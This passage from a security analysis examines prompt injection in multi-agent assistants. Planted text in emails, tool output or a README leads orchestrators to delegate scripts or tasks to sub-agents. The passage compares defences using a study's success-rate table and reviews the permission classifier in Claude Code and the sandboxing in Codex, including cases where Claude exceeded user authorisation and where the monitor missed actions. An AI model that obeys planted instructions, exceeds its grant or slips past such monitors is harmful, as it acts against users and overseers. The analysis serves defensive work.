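The confused deputy is also harder to stop than the result suggests, because it already has the authority the attacker wants. A broker that checks only authorisation would approve the action unless the grant were narrow enough to exclude it. If the email assistant always holds the right to run code, because the user sometimes needs calculations, the orchestrator is allowed to pass that right to the code runner along with the stranger's script. The user's grant therefore has to be specific to each request, so someone has to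 predict what each request will need, and the assistant will fail when the prediction is too narrow.

### Asking the user before a risky delegation

The assistant could instead ask the user whether to run a program from a stranger's message. A user who wanted only a summary has good reason to say no, as with the request to open the windows in the Gemini study. Of the four defences, this one best allows unexpected but legitimate work, since the user can say yes when an attachment needs unpacking.

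As with the Gemini attacks, this defense works less well when the attacker's request resembles the user's own, for instance if the user had asked for help opening the attachment. The wording of the assistant's question also matters. "Run the decoder?" omits the fact the user needs, that a stranger supplied the decoder.

People also stop reading prompts they see all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and describes the resulting "approval fatigue". Prompts therefore rarely stop an action, but the 93% is not an error rate, because most prompts concern harmless actions.

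According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, if a user answers a background sub-agent's prompt by granting permission for the rest of the session, that permission also applies to the main conversation. As with ServiceNow's supervised mode, an assistant that works overnight has nobody available to approve its requests.

### Four defences against 14 routes

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how much several defences helped, separately and together. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 routes by which planted text could make an agent act outside its permitted scope, with 50 attack texts for each route, or 700 in all.

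Two of the researchers' defences resemble ones described above. Signed messages record which agents contributed to them, and each role has a fixed set of tools. A third defence, anomaly detection, compares messages with a graph of expected communication, but it flags deviations instead of approving or blocking each call in advance. The fourth is a filter at each agent's boundary that checks for instructions in what should be data. The researchers didn't test human approval.

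The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column weights each group by its number of routes.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's decisions (3) | All 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
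| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy give 4.2% as the overall rate with all four defences. Weighting their own group figures gives:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation reproduces the reported 31.2% for the undefended system, so 4.2% is probably an error. Some of the success rates with the defences on are also impossible with 50 attempts per route. For messages between agents, 1.2% of 200 attempts would be 2.4 successful attacks, which isn't a whole number. The researchers may have run a different number of trials with the defences on, but they don't report a different number.

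The 43% rate for tool output is 86 successes in 200 attempts. The researchers ran each route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates, so a system running on just one of them would have the same rate or a lower one. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Two routes most resemble a spawning attack. In one, planted text led an agent to request work from agents outside the intended chain in 13 of 50 attempts (26%). In the other, it led the orchestrator to send a task to the wrong agent in 16 of 50 (32%). The paper does not report separate results for these routes with the defences in place.

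The boundary filter made the largest difference by itself, cutting the overall rate by about 13 percentage points. Limiting tools by role made the smallest, cutting it by about five points. The researchers say this limit stopped every attempt they saw to use a forbidden tool, but an agent can still leak data or approve a bad document with tools it is allowed to use.

The result for signed messages is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has taken in a stranger's instruction will still sign the message that passes it on. The email assistant's mail agent, for example, would validly sign its report about the script. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents attacks by three of the four routes between agents. The fourth, which floods an agent with text until its original instructions no longer fit, succeeded 28% of the time without defences. If signing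 had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average success rate across the four would be 7%, not 2.8%. Something else must have helped, perhaps the record of contributors or the quarantining of suspect messages.

The attackers did not adapt to the four defences. The researchers revised failed attack texts to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, then used a fixed set of texts throughout. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better, citing a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time, but argue that no wording can get an attacker past a cryptographic signature or an access rule. That is a good argument for limits on tools, which don't depend on wording, but it doesn't cover the filter, a trained classifier that accounts for much of the improvement. The combined rate is therefore best read as the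 success rate of attackers who don't know about the defences.

The filter also wrongly flags 2.3% of messages. Paul and Nandy describe a workflow with 15 messages between agents. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a workflow would be:

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁵ ≈ 29%

What that costs depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the workflow stops, more than a quarter of legitimate jobs would fail.

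### What Claude Code checks

Claude Code users can forbid particular sub-agents or turn off delegation. They can also list the sub-agents that may start, but Anthropic says this works only for a main session launched as a named agent. Claude Code ignores the list if it appears in a sub-agent's own definition. By default, sub-agents can nest three levels deep and 20 can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session. These settings control which sub-agents start and how many run at once, but not what the main agent tells them to do.

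A separate check covers the brief. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the usual starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise accounts start in a mode where the user approves most actions. The classifier examines a sub-agent's work at three points:

- Before the sub-agent starts, it reads the brief and can block the delegation.
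- While the sub-agent runs, it checks actions under the same rules as in the main session.
- When the sub-agent finishes, it reviews everything the sub-agent did and can attach a warning to the report.

Auto mode also suspends any rule the user has set to approve all delegations automatically.

Anthropic explains the first check in terms similar to He and colleagues'. Inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's brief replaces the user's message, so the sub-agent's tasks "look fully authorized". When the orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier can still detect that the orchestrator, not the user, chose it.

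The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not what tools return. In the email example, it would receive a request for a summary followed by a brief to run a script, and it could detect the mismatch without the stranger's message. Text from that message could still reach the classifier if the orchestrator copied it into the brief.

A mismatch is harder to see when the attacker's task resembles the user's. In the experiments by He and colleagues, both tasks involved setting up a project, and the attack succeeded on Claude Code even with automatic review switched on. They tested version 2.1.210, and Claude Code has checked briefs since version 2.1.178. Anthropic has since added to the list of actions the classifier blocks, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment on a later version.

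In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for unauthorised actions could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A brief that looks like part of the user's request could lead to the same mistake. These tests used an older classifier model than the current default, and none tested planted text that causes delegation.

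The check on return is weaker than the one at the start because it can warn the main agent but can't withhold the report. If a separate safety check prevents the review, Claude Code still delivers the report, marked as unreviewed. In either case the sub-agent has already acted, so a warning can keep the main agent from believing a false report but can't undo harm such as a deleted database.

Outside auto mode, Claude Code still scans and labels each report, but Anthropic says the scan never removes anything or assesses whether content is malicious.

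### What Codex checks

Codex relies more on limiting what a sub-agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and the operating system restricts it, typically to the current project's folder. Sub-agents inherit these limits and any exceptions to them. If the user starts Codex with the `--yolo` option, which removes both the restrictions and the approval prompts, its sub-agents also run without them, even if their own definitions set stricter rules.

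OpenAI has loosened the conditions for starting a sub-agent in Codex. An earlier version of its *Subagents* documentation states that Codex creates sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks, and that by default those sub-agents can't create more. The newer documentation says that Codex also delegates when an AGENTS.md file or a skill (a set of stored instructions) contains instructions to do so. AGENTS.md often comes with a repository, so someone who can write to that file can now request delegation through a supported feature.

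The earlier rule may have been a weak barrier anyway. In tests by He and colleagues, text in a README got Codex to delegate on the first attempt every time, although a README is neither a user's request nor an AGENTS.md file. This suggests that the rule guided the model's behaviour but the harness didn't enforce it.

When a sub-agent needs approval, Codex shows which one is asking and lets the user open its conversation before deciding. This partly addresses the problem of vague prompts, since the user can look for where the request came from. If nobody is available to answer, the action fails and the parent receives an error. When the sub-agent finishes, the main agent includes its results in a combined answer. OpenAI describes no check on those results comparable to Claude Code's.

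OpenAI uses stricter settings for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer and doesn't let anyone turn off the sandbox. Codex can reach the internet destinations its work normally requires but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Under these settings, a stranger's script could still damage files in the project folder, but it would need approval to send those files to a server Codex had never used.
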